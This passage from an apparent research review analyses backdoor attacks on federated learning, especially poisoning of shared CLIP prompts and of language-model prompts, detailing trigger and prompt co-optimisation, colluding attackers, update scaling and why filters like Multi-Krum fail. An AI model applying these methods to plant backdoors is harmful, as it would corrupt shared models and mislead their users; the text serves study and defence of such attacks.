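A federation can also run without a central server, with each client exchanging models with a few neighbours and combining them with its own. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested whether server defences still work when each client runs them on its neighbours' models. Most of their experiments used 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and 15% of the clients were malicious.

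They directly compared training with and without a central server in one case, a Neurotoxin attack on a model that recognises human activities from smartphone sensors. With a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the ASR at about 16% to 21%, and the backdoor did not persist after the attack ended. Without a server, the ASR was higher under both defences and the backdoor lasted longer. DeepSight, which inspects models for signs of a backdoor, and clipping with weak noise had already done poorly with a server, and the ASR under both rose to nearly 100% without one.

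Bouchiha and colleagues give two reasons. A client sees only its neighbours, so it has fewer honest models to compare with a suspicious one. Its own model also absorbs some of the poison over time, so poisoned models stop looking unusual. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers one attack on one small dataset, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other systems.

Their larger set of experiments, all without a server, provides the clearest measurement of how uneven data affect a filter. They attacked a classifier of German traffic signs, once with IID data and once with uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). The figures are the highest ASR on any honest client.

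| Attack | Multi-Krum, IID | Multi-Krum, non-IID | FLAME, IID | FLAME, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 6.0% | 77.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| A3FL | 4.9% | 85.1% | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| IBA | 4.6% | 84.1% | 10.0% | 67.9% |

Multi-Krum went from almost complete protection to almost none against all three attacks. FLAME remained effective against Neurotoxin but not against IBA. The exact values are less certain than the pattern for Multi-Krum, because a separate analysis in the same paper reports an ASR of only 3% to 6% for FLAME against A3FL on non-IID traffic signs, and the paper does not explain the difference.

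IBA reached an ASR of at least 67.7% on CIFAR-10 against all thirteen defences, whether the data was distributed evenly or unevenly. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's classes, which they consider easier to confuse. The trigger would probably also have caused some of these misclassifications without a backdoor, judging by Dao and colleagues' measurements before any poisoning.

### Five conclusions from the work on unimodal models

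The studies of image, text and sensor models support five general conclusions, though not equally well.

1. Averaging dilutes a lone attacker, unless the attacker scales its update or takes part repeatedly.
2. The attack shows in the size or direction of the update. This is reliable for scaled updates. Unscaled ones often pass, and on FEMNIST some looked more typical than honest updates.
3. The backdoor fades when the attacker leaves, though the speed varies widely.
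4. Rare inputs are the easiest to capture. BackFed's results support this for handwriting but not for CIFAR-10.
5. Differences among clients weaken filtering. This holds for filters that expect honest updates to be alike, which includes Krum and FLAME's clustering step, while FoolsGold works better when honest clients differ.

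## How a shared prompt steers a frozen vision-language model

In federated prompt tuning, clients share only a few thousand numbers. An attacker's options depend on where those numbers enter the frozen model.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into an embedding, and the text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the version most studies of federated prompt tuning use. OpenAI trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of its own caption, and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Images and texts therefore share one embedding space, in which a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog".

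The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), gives two reasons for learning from captions. They are easier to collect in large numbers than hand-made labels, and they connect images to language, so the model can sort images into classes for which it never had labelled examples. To set up such a classifier, someone puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]" and runs the results through the text encoder. This gives one embedding per class, the class vector. The model then assigns an image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's embedding. The probability of class i for image x is

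p(i | x) = exp(cos(f(x), wᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), wⱼ) / τ)

Here f(x) is the image's embedding, wᵢ is the vector of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. This formula, called a softmax, turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. The constant τ, which CLIP learns in training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If τ is 0.01, the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "cat" and 0.28 with "dog", the probability of "cat" is 88%. A small shift in a class vector can therefore change the model's answer.

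### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

The wording of the template matters more than one might expect. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the hand-written words with learned ones, a method they call CoOp. The text encoder's input for class i becomes

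[v₁] [v₂] … [v_M] [class i]

Each v is a token of 512 numbers, the same size as CLIP's word vectors, but it doesn't have to match a real word. Training needs only a few labelled images. It adjusts the tokens by passing the gradient of the classification error back through the text encoder, while both encoders stay frozen. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average across eleven datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite images.

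Nobody can check such a prompt by reading it. Zhou and colleagues looked up the real word closest to each learned token. For a dataset of cats and dogs, the words included "fluffy" and "paw", but together they made no sense. They also warn that the nearest word may not reflect what a token does.

All classes normally share the same tokens. In a variant of CoOp, each class has its own, so training can change one class vector without changing the others. This multiplies the number of parameters by the number of classes. For a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, using 16 tokens requires 8,192 parameters if the classes share them and 835,584 if each class has its own. With fewer than eight images per class, the variant usually did worse than shared tokens.

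### Averaging prompts across clients

*PromptFL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to federated learning. Each client holds a copy of CLIP but trains and sends only the prompt, and the server averages the prompts as it would average weights. The next table compares the number of trained parameters with CLIP's total of 150 million when it uses the ViT-B/16 image encoder. The third row is for CoCoOp, which adapts the prompt to each image.

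| Trained part | Parameters | Share of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 shared tokens | 2,048 | 0.0014% |
| 16 shared tokens | 8,192 | 0.0055% |
| 4 shared tokens and CoCoOp's extra network | 34,816 | 0.023% |
| All of CLIP | 150,000,000 | 100% |

*SABRE-FL* trains a 4-token prompt, and *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time* trains a 16-token one. At four bytes per number, a 16-token prompt takes up about 33 kilobytes. Guo and colleagues estimate that a phone would need nine hours to send and receive a model with 100 million weights over 100 rounds. With shared prompts, most of the communication is a single 600-megabyte download of CLIP, which takes about a minute and a half.

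Shared prompts also lose less accuracy when clients' data differ. In a Caltech101 test, Guo and colleagues gave each client classes that no other client had. Accuracy was 94.1% with shared prompts and 29.9% when the clients fine-tuned and averaged all the weights of an image classifier. When every client had the same classes, the two methods reached 94.7% and 93.1%. Shared prompts likely lose less accuracy because CLIP's text encoder already gives a sensible vector for a class the client has never seen.

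### Why a text prompt cannot respond to a trigger

Let g be the text encoder, P the shared tokens and cᵢ the name of class i. The class vector is

wᵢ = g(P, cᵢ)

The image x does not appear in this formula, so the class vectors are the same for an ordinary image and for one with a trigger, whatever an attacker does to P. For the same reason, CoOp has to pass the prompts through the text encoder only once for a whole batch of images.

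A trigger can therefore affect the result only through the image's embedding. Suppose x is an ordinary image of class y, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and t is the target class. With all vectors scaled to length one, cosine similarity is the same as the dot product, and the target's lead over the correct class is

lead(x) = f(x) · (w_t − w_y)

A working backdoor needs a negative lead on the ordinary image and a positive one on the triggered image. Subtracting the first from the second gives

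(f(x′) − f(x)) · (w_t − w_y) > 0

If the trigger leaves the embedding unchanged, the left side is zero and no text prompt can create the backdoor. The trigger must also move the embedding in a direction that favours the target class, far enough to overcome that class's deficit on the ordinary image. The prompt controls only w_t − w_y. With more than two classes, the target must outscore every other class, and *SABRE-FL* states the condition in this form.

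A two-dimensional example shows how the prompt and the trigger work together. The class vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". An ordinary cat photograph has the embedding (0.90, 0.44). A trigger moves it to (0.75, 0.66), which is still closer to "cat". The attacker then poisons the prompt so that the dog vector rotates 10 degrees towards the cat vector, to about (0.17, 0.98). The triggered image is now closer to "dog", while the ordinary photograph is still closer to "cat".

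| Image | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" before the rotation | Similarity to "dog" after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Cat with the trigger | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The model now classifies the triggered cat image as a dog, with a similarity of 0.78 to "dog" and 0.75 to "cat", but still classifies the ordinary cat image correctly. With τ = 0.01, the 0.03 difference gives "dog" a probability of about 95% for the triggered image.

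Measured from the cat vector, the ordinary image lies at 26 degrees, and the trigger shifts it to 41. The boundary between the classes is halfway between their vectors, so rotating the dog vector moves the boundary from 45 degrees to 40, just past the triggered image. Without the trigger, the attacker would have to rotate the dog vector 38 degrees to bring the boundary below 26, and the ordinary cat image would also be classified as a dog.

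In this example, the rotation also makes the model classify any ordinary cat photograph between 40 and 45 degrees as a dog, so clean accuracy falls if there are many of them. The attack works because the rotation brings all cats closer to the boundary, shrinking the ordinary cat's margin from 0.46 to 0.31. The poisoned prompt doesn't make the model more sensitive to the trigger, which increased the dog's lead by 0.37 before the rotation and by 0.34 afterwards.

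With more dimensions, an attacker may be able to avoid misclassifying ordinary images. Suppose that ordinary images always have a third coordinate of 0, and that a different trigger moves the cat image to (0.72, 0.64, 0.27). The attacker tilts the dog vector 10 degrees towards the third axis and the cat vector 10 degrees away from it. The triggered image now has a similarity of 0.68 with "dog" and 0.66 with "cat". For ordinary images, both similarities shrink by the same factor, so none changes class. CLIP's embedding space has 512 dimensions, which leaves more room for such directions than this example does, but the attacker still needs a prompt that produces the right tilts.

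Poisoning a text prompt changes much less of the model than the earlier attacks on image classifiers did. When Gu and colleagues trained a network on images with a bright corner pixel, every layer could change until the network responded to that pixel. When the image encoder is frozen, poisoned training can only use the encoder's existing response to the trigger pattern, so an arbitrary patch may be a poor trigger.

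The frozen encoder also helps the attacker. Every client has a copy of it, so a malicious client can measure in advance how far a trigger moves an embedding. Honest training never changes that shift and can only move the class vectors back. With text prompts on Caltech101, *ShadowFPT* reports an average ASR of 49.75% for an optimised trigger with an unpoisoned prompt, and 90.36% when the attacker also poisoned the prompt.

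### Prompts that depend on the image

CoOp's fixed tokens tend to suit the classes in the training data and work less well on others. Across eleven datasets, they gave an average accuracy of 82.7% on the classes used in training and 63.2% on new classes from the same datasets, where hand-written prompts reached 74.2%. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, addressed this with CoCoOp, which adjusts the tokens for each image:

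vₘ(x) = vₘ + h(f(x))

CoCoOp uses a small network, h, to turn the image's embedding into 512 numbers, which it then adds to every token. Accuracy on new classes rose to 71.7%, while accuracy on the training classes fell slightly, to 80.5%. Because the class vectors depend on the image, each image needs its own pass through the text encoder.

Image-dependent prompts also remove the restriction on the attacker, because a trigger can then change the text encoder's output as well as the image encoder's. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses them for this reason. It studies non-federated prompt training, in which a customer uses a prompt-learning service run by the attacker, so no honest updates dilute the backdoor.

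The trigger must still shift the image's embedding here, because h has no other input, but the direction of the shift matters much less. The attacker can train h to rotate the dog vector only when it receives embeddings like those the trigger produces. Ordinary cat images near the boundary then keep their class, which a fixed rotation in the two-dimensional example could not achieve.

A visual prompt is a set of learned tokens that enter the image encoder with the image patches. The encoder's weights stay frozen, but its output now depends on both the image and the tokens. Without changing the class vectors, an attacker can train the tokens to enlarge the shift that a trigger causes in this output, or to create a shift where the original encoder hardly responds to the trigger.

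Joint prompts add tokens to both encoders, and the two sets of tokens can be independent or linked. *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains federated prompts to resist adversarial examples, uses a small network to generate the visual tokens from the text tokens, so a change to the text prompt also changes the image embeddings. The clients train and share both the text tokens and this network.

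| Prompt | Class vectors | Image embedding | Can the trained part respond to a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (CoOp, PromptFL) | The same for every image | From the frozen encoder alone | No |
| Image-conditioned text (CoCoOp) | Different for each image | From the frozen encoder alone | Yes, if the trigger moves the embedding |
| Visual | The same for every image | From the image and the learned tokens | Yes |
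| Joint | The same for every image in the designs above | From the image and the learned tokens | Yes |

Studies don't always make clear which kind of prompt they tested. *SABRE-FL* gives the classification formula for fixed text tokens, but its description of the attack includes a generator that adapts the prompts to the image's features. If the clients shared that generator, the experiments were closer to CoCoOp than to PromptFL and provide weaker evidence of what a plain text prompt can do.

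### Scaling a prompt before the average

In theory, model replacement works on an averaged prompt as it does on averaged weights. Suppose 20 clients count equally and the attacker wants to move one number in the prompt from 0.02 to 0.05. If the honest clients' changes cancel out, the attacker has to multiply its change of 0.03 by 20, so it sends 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62. CoOp starts its tokens at random values with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a server that inspects individual prompts would easily notice 0.62 early in training. Clipping also works on prompt updates as it does on weight updates.

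It is less certain that the attack would work as well in practice. An exact replacement produces the class vectors the attacker planned, but if the honest clients' changes don't cancel, the new prompt is slightly off. Because the text encoder is a deep nonlinear network, the resulting error in the class vectors may not be proportional to the error in the prompt. In the two-dimensional example, the triggered cat becomes a dog only once the dog vector has rotated by more than about 7 degrees. A prompt that makes half of the planned change might rotate it by 2, 5 or 9 degrees. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an approximate scaling factor was enough for full models, which are also nonlinear, but that doesn't establish whether it would be enough for prompts.

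A short prompt may also have too little capacity for both the ordinary task and the backdoor. With 100 classes, the class vectors contain 51,200 numbers, but a 4-token prompt has only 2,048, so the attacker cannot place each vector independently. Moving all the vectors by the same amount achieves little, because the difference w_t − w_y then changes only through rescaling the vectors to length one. The prompt has to move the target's vector differently from the others, even though every class shares the same prompt tokens. Separate tokens for each class would make this easier.

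However, the number of parameters is an imperfect guide to capacity. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found almost the same accuracy on the training classes with prompts of 4 tokens (76.5%) and 60 tokens (76.2%). A prompt of 8,192 numbers can also change many of CLIP's answers, as the gain of more than 45 points on satellite images shows. A backdoor that relies on a strong trigger may need only a small change to the class vectors, as in the example.

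Making the backdoor last could be a bigger problem for the attacker. Methods like Neurotoxin put a backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change. But every token in a shared text prompt contributes to every class vector, so each honest client's training probably changes nearly all of the prompt's values. That may leave few unused directions for a backdoor, even though the embedding space has plenty. This is an inference from how the prompt works, and measuring which parts of the prompt honest clients leave unchanged would test it.

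Clients may not use the averaged prompt alone. In *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*, each of 20 clients fine-tunes the shared prompt on its own data after federated training ends. It then uses the fine-tuned prompt alongside the shared prompt and the fixed words "a photo of a [class]". An attacker cannot poison the fixed words through the server.

*SABRE-FL* tested only data poisoning and leaves model poisoning to future work, so it provides no direct evidence on scaled prompts. In *ShadowFPT*, the malicious client trains on triggered images and uploads the resulting prompt without scaling it.

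## Training the trigger and the prompt together

The earliest backdoor tested in federated prompt tuning failed. In *FedPrompt*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) tuned language models instead of CLIP and concluded that shared prompts resist ordinary data poisoning. Their attacker used a fixed trigger word. The attacks that later succeeded on CLIP train the trigger and the prompt together.

### A fixed trigger word

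Zhao and colleagues froze three pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5) and put 20 learned tokens in front of each input text. For BERT, these tokens had about 16,000 parameters, or 0.014% of the model's size. The model filled in a missing word after the text, which stood for one of two labels, such as "positive" or "negative".

Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, each training for up to 1,000 steps per round. In every round, the same client added the trigger word to its training texts, gave them the attacker's label and sent its prompt without scaling it.

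The attack had almost no effect. Across eight datasets, three models, and both IID and non-IID data, poisoning changed the ASR by −5.3 to +5.8 percentage points. The table shows some results for BERT with IID data.

| Dataset and task | ASR, unpoisoned prompt | ASR, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Enron, spam detection | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Lingspam, spam detection | 0.0% | 4.0% |
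| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another | 35.2% | 31.2% |

The unpoisoned column matters because a model can give the attacker's label by mistake. On RTE, which has two labels, BERT was right only 54.9% of the time, so an ASR of about a third doesn't indicate a backdoor.

The prompt had enough capacity to learn the backdoor. On SST-2, the malicious client's prompt reached an ASR of 100% after one round of local training, while the averaged prompt's ASR stayed near its starting level. Zhao and colleagues think that averaging cancelled the backdoor, and the gap between the local and averaged prompts supports this explanation. In this setup, the learned tokens and the text pass through the same network, so the prompt can interact with the trigger word, whereas CLIP encodes the text prompt separately from the image.

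This attack was weak, however. It used a single client sending unscaled updates, a naive approach that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found to fail on full models. Dao and colleagues had more success with a fixed pattern and the same share of attackers, but they trained all the weights and attacked repeatedly over 300 rounds. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only against ordinary poisoning and acknowledge that methods designed to attack federated learning might still work. As further protection, they planned to have the server look for prompts with an unusual mean or standard deviation, and to add noise after averaging.

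### Learning the trigger and the prompt in one place

BadCLIP, a non-federated attack by Bai and colleagues, replaces the fixed trigger with learned noise that covers the whole image. As in CoCoOp, a small network produces the prompt tokens from the image's embedding, so the trigger also affects the class vectors.

The attacker trains the noise δ and the network's weights θ to minimise

E[ −log p(t | x + δ) ] + E[ −log p(y | x) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

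Here x is a training image, y is its correct class, t is the target class, and p is the probability the model gives to a class. The first term is small when the model assigns noisy images to the target class, and the second is small when it classifies ordinary images correctly. As in IBA, ε limits the change to each pixel. Bai and colleagues set it to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Training starts with three passes over the data that update only the noise and leave the network at its random starting weights. Ten more passes then train both. The three-pass warm-up had little effect on the ASR, but it raised clean accuracy, a combined score for classes used in training and new ones, from 71.9% to 74.0%.

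Bai and colleagues tested the attack on eleven datasets, with 16 images per class. They trained on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves. They also ran a version with fixed tokens, like CoOp's. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy, training classes | ASR, training classes | Clean accuracy, new classes | ASR, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
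| Fixed tokens | 76.2% | 95.3% | 62.7% | 2.2% |
| Tokens that depend on the image | 79.6% | 99.5% | 69.9% | 99.0% |

A fixed text prompt therefore worked almost as well for the attacker as one that depends on the image when the classes stayed the same, but was useless when they changed. This is probably because joint training fits the noise to the vectors of the training classes, and new class names produce different vectors. A prompt that depends on the image can adapt the new vectors whenever it receives a triggered embedding. After training on ImageNet, this kind of prompt transferred the backdoor to ten other datasets and reached an ASR of 100% on nine of them.

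Two further observations suggest that the text encoder is responsible for much of the attack's effect in this version. Triggered images were most similar to the target class when both encoders received triggered inputs. The embeddings of triggered images from ten ImageNet classes also stayed grouped by original class, whereas in image-only models they tend to form one cluster.

The attack needed little noise and little data. In Bai and colleagues' tests on three datasets, the ASR hardly changed as the noise limit varied between 1 and 4. With a single training image per class, the ASR was 88.3% on Caltech101 and 98.0% on a dataset of cars. When they replaced the ViT-B/16 image encoder with a ResNet-50, an older type of network, the ASR stayed above 99%.

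A different attack, by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), is also called *BadCLIP*. It targets the contrastive training of CLIP itself, so the backdoor is in the encoders and not in a prompt. Only the method of Bai and colleagues carries over directly to federated prompt tuning.

### The same attack with a quarter of the clients

*SABRE-FL* moved this attack into federated learning. By default, 25% of the clients are malicious. Each malicious client adds noise to some of its images, relabels them as the first class in the dataset, and optimises the noise together with its prompt. It then sends the prompt to a server that uses FedAvg. The encoder is CLIP's ViT-B/16, the prompt has four tokens, the noise limit is again 4, and there are eight images per class.

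The five datasets cover flower species, breeds of cats and dogs (Pets), textures (DTD), aircraft models and dishes of food. The last column shows results from repeating the experiment with 32 clients.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR | ASR, 32 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 32.3% | 32.8% | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Flowers | 80.9% | 77.9% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
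| DTD | 65.2% | 65.6% | 34.8% | 46.8% |
| Food101 | 90.7% | 90.0% | 20.6% | 32.2% |
| Pets | 94.5% | 94.2% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

The results are well below those of the centralised attack, which reached at least 98.7% on each of these datasets for the classes used in training. The study attributes the difference to averaging with honest clients' prompts. Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on Flowers, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably miss the attack.

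The backdoor became much stronger with more attackers. When half or more of the clients were malicious, the ASR exceeded 80% on most datasets and approached 100% at the largest share tested. Even the default share of malicious clients is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic when the clients are phones.

More training images also helped the attacker. The ASR rose as the number of images per class increased from 2 to 16, and at 16 it exceeded 85% on both Aircraft and Food101. The study suggests that prompts memorise poisoned examples more strongly when they have more data. But the number of passes over the data was fixed, so adding images also gave the attacker more steps to improve the noise, which may be another reason for the rise.

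An appendix varies the noise limit and the number of passes spent on optimising the trigger. The table gives the ASR without any defence.

| Setting | Aircraft | DTD | Food101 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (limit 4, three passes) | 93.9% | 34.8% | 20.6% | 16.3% |
| Limit 2 | 80.0% | 27.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Limit 8 | 92.7% | 51.4% | 33.5% | 6.0% |
| One pass | 61.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
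| Five passes | 87.6% | 41.8% | 22.6% | 6.3% |

On DTD and Food101, stronger noise and longer optimisation both raised the ASR. In the centralised attack, increasing the noise limit above 1 had barely raised it. The federated attack may depend more on the noise because averaging weakens the attacker's prompt, which would explain the difference.

Pets doesn't follow the pattern. Its ASR was 27.3% with the weaker noise and 6.0% with the stronger, and the paper's other undefended runs on Pets range from 5.8% to 25.9%. Small differences between settings on this dataset may therefore be due to chance. Making the data more uneven, by lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.9 to 0.1, had no consistent effect. ASR stayed between 81.3% and 86.7% on Aircraft, while on Food101 it moved between 14.7% and 71.6% in no clear order.

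It is also unclear whether these numbers describe the fixed tokens in the paper's formula or the image-dependent generator in its diagrams. According to the appendix, the model follows the set-up of Bai and colleagues, so the generator is more likely. If so, an attacker had more than four tokens to poison.

For a classifier whose classes don't change, the uncertainty may have little effect on the attack success rate, because fixed tokens reached 95.3% in the centralised comparison. The uncertainty matters more for the explanation, because honest clients' updates could also be erasing a generator's learned response to the noise.

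### Colluding clients with one trigger

*BadPromptFL* is based on PromptFL, so its clients share only fixed text tokens. Its malicious clients also cooperate outside the federation. For each batch of data, a malicious client

1. adds the current trigger τ to copies of its images and pairs them with the target class,
2. changes its prompt P so that ordinary images keep their correct classes and the triggered ones move closer to the target's class vector,
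3. changes τ to bring the triggered images still closer to that vector.

The part of the loss that plants the backdoor is

−cos( f(x + τ), g(P, c_t) )

where f and g are again CLIP's image and text encoders and c_t is the name of the target class. Lowering this loss raises the similarity between the triggered image and the target. Changing P moves the class vector, and changing τ moves the image's embedding. The paper alternates between them because it expects the two sets of gradients to interfere if one step changes both.

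At the end of the round, each malicious client uploads its prompt like any other client. It hides its trigger from the server but sends it privately to the other attackers, who average their triggers and start the next round from the result. If three attackers have changed the same pixel by +8, +5 and +2, the shared trigger changes it by +5. If every trigger stays within the limit, so does the average, but opposite changes can cancel out, as +8, −8 and 0 do. Starting every round from the same trigger should keep the attackers' versions similar, much as a common starting model makes averaging work in FedAvg.

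The trigger can change each pixel by at most 8/255, twice the limit in *SABRE-FL*. The paper measures how visible the change is with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for fainter noise. The ratio is about 35 decibels, compared with an average of 40.5 in the centralised attack. These values correspond to typical pixel changes of about 4.5 and 2.4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Training ran for 100 rounds with six labelled images per class. In each round, every client made five passes over its data. The paper gives results for two image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on eight datasets. In the non-IID experiments, no two clients held the same class. The table shows the ASR on the four datasets that both federated studies used.

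| Dataset | ResNet-50, IID | ResNet-50, non-IID | ViT-B/16, IID | ViT-B/16, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.4% | 96.0% | 85.5% | 95.1% |
| Flowers | 81.3% | 98.6% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| DTD | 83.0% | 82.3% | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Pets | 63.0% | 31.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% |

On the other four datasets, which contain everyday objects, cars, satellite images and human actions, the ASR ranged from 66.6% to 99.5%. It was highest on satellite images (EuroSAT) with the ViT encoder and non-IID data. Pets had the lowest ASR of the eight datasets in all four columns.

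With IID data, the attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The loss with non-IID data is less clear, because the row for training without an attack seems to contain figures in the wrong columns. It lists 64.53% for both Flowers and DTD with ResNet-50, and for Flowers with ViT it repeats the accuracy of the untuned model. The paper's text describes a small drop on Flowers, from 64.5% to 61.1%, but those are the figures for DTD, and the accuracy on Flowers under attack was 91.8%.

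Non-IID data didn't consistently weaken the backdoor. With the ViT encoder, the ASR was at least as high as with IID data on all eight datasets, while with ResNet-50 it fell sharply on Pets and Cars. In a separate test on four datasets, which did not include Pets, the ASR stayed above 70% even with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1.

The ASR was high within the first 10 to 20 rounds. It also rose with the share of attackers, which the paper varied from 10% to 40% on Flowers, EuroSAT, DTD and a human action dataset. Above 20%, the ASR approached 100% in most cases. The paper doesn't report the share used for its main results, which makes those results harder to compare with other studies'.

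The paper's convergence proof bounds how much the attackers can disturb ordinary training. If a share ρ of the clients is malicious and each of their steps adds at most δ to the honest gradient, the squared disturbance, averaged over the local steps, is at most ρ²δ² when all clients take part. Halving the share of attackers therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound is consistent with the small losses of clean accuracy, but it does not establish whether the prompt learns the backdoor, because that also depends on the direction of the disturbance.

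### Why the two federated studies differ

With the same ViT-B/16 encoder, *BadPromptFL* reached an ASR of 63% to 68% on Pets, and *SABRE-FL* reached 16.3%. The figures were 67% to 71% against 34.8% on DTD, and 83% to 95% against 41.7% on Flowers. The results were similar only on Aircraft, where both attacks nearly always worked.

The two federated studies probably used the same encoder weights, so the weights are unlikely to be responsible. *BadPromptFL* says its encoder was pretrained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, whereas *SABRE-FL* used OpenAI's original weights. But the accuracies *BadPromptFL* reports for the untuned ViT model are within 1.3 points of those Bai and colleagues found for OpenAI's model on all eight datasets.

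The larger noise limit explains only part of the gap. When *SABRE-FL* doubled its limit to 8, the ASR on DTD rose from 34.8% to 51.4%, closing about half of the gap with the other study's results. On Pets it was 6.0%, so the larger limit can't explain the gap there.

Training time is a more likely explanation. *SABRE-FL* trained for ten passes over the data in total, and *BadPromptFL* for 500. *BadPromptFL*'s ASR became high within 10 to 20 rounds, but by then each client had already made 50 to 100 passes. Its attackers therefore had far more opportunities to adjust the trigger to the averaged prompt and to restore whatever averaging had removed. Long training is not enough by itself, though. Zhao and colleagues' malicious client was also present in every round and took up to 20,000 steps in total, but achieved almost nothing with its fixed trigger word.

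Collusion probably helped too. In *SABRE-FL*, each malicious client optimises its own noise, so the poisoned prompts may be fitted to several different triggers. The attackers in *BadPromptFL* exchange triggers and all train on nearly the same one, so their contributions to the average should reinforce each other. It is unclear how much this matters, because separate attackers who optimise noise for the same encoder and target may arrive at similar patterns anyway. Running *BadPromptFL* without the exchange would measure the effect, but the paper doesn't include this test.

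*SABRE-FL* used eight images per class and *BadPromptFL* used six. More images strengthened the attack in *SABRE-FL*'s tests, so this difference would instead favor *SABRE-FL*'s attack. The share of attackers could matter a great deal, but without the figure for *BadPromptFL*'s main experiments, we can't tell which attack it would favor.

### Why Pets resists and Aircraft yields

Pets had the lowest ASR in both federated studies, although the studies differ in many other ways. Yet the noise does work on Pets when training is centralised. In the attack of Bai and colleagues, the ASR for the classes used in training was 98.7% on Pets and 99.9% on Aircraft. The large difference between the two datasets appears only when the attacker has to share the prompt with honest clients.

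One explanation, which neither federated study tested, is that the attack relies more on the prompt for some datasets than for others. A trigger has to move an image's embedding across the boundary between its own class and the target. CLIP separates breeds of cats and dogs well, with a clean accuracy of about 94%, so most of those images should be far from that boundary. It classifies only about a third of the aircraft correctly. Photographs of similar aircraft probably have similar embeddings, so a small shift from the noise may be enough to change the prediction. On Pets, the attacker would then also need the prompt to move the boundary, and averaging weakens that part of the attack.

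The centralised results on Pets fit this account. The backdoored prompt's accuracy on new Pets classes was 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp, the image-dependent method without a backdoor. This gap was the largest on any of the eleven datasets, which suggests that planting the backdoor distorted the prompt more on Pets than elsewhere.

Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to which datasets are vulnerable. On Caltech101, the ViT model in *BadPromptFL* classified over 95% of ordinary images correctly, more than on Pets, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92.2%. In *SABRE-FL*, Flowers had both a higher clean accuracy and a higher ASR than DTD. The target class may matter as much as the dataset. *SABRE-FL* always used the first class as the target, and some classes may be easier than others to make a model predict. Repeating the attack with each Pets breed as the target would show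 whether the dataset is resistant in general or only when the first class is the target.

If this account is right that noise causes most of the successful attacks on Aircraft, then with an unpoisoned prompt the trigger should often succeed on Aircraft and mostly fail on Pets. Neither federated study reports ASR with an unpoisoned prompt, so their ASRs combine the effect of the poisoned prompt with that of the noise alone. *ShadowFPT* measures the two effects separately, but its trigger is a visible patch rather than faint noise.

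## Triggers aimed at the frozen image encoder, and whether the result is still a backdoor

Every client in federated prompt tuning holds the same frozen CLIP image encoder, so an attacker can prepare a trigger for it before the federation starts training. *ShadowFPT* uses this approach and gets higher success rates than any of the older attacks it tests on shared prompts. But on the one dataset where it tested the trigger without any poisoning, the trigger still achieved more than half of that success rate.

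### Preparing the patch

The trigger is a 32 × 32 pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder takes 224 × 224 pixel images and cuts them into 196 squares, so the trigger fills four of these, or 2% of the image. Every layer of the encoder mixes information between all the squares, so a trigger in one corner can change the embedding of the whole image. The paper mentions no limit on the trigger's colours, so people would probably notice it, unlike the faint noise in *SABRE-FL* and *BadPromptFL*.

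In the first stage, the attacker trains only the pixels of the patch. One part of the loss pulls triggered images towards the name of the target class:

L_text = E[ 1 − cos(f(x′), z_t) ]

Here x′ is an image with the patch, f is the image encoder, and z_t is the target class's text embedding, averaged over hand-written templates such as "a photo of a [class]". The attacker doesn't need the federation's learned prompt, because it uses these templates instead.

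The other part of the loss acts inside the image encoder. For each of K chosen layers, the attacker averages the layer's output over real images of the target class, which gives a prototype μₗ. It then computes

L_layer = E[ (1/K) Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x′), μₗ)) ]

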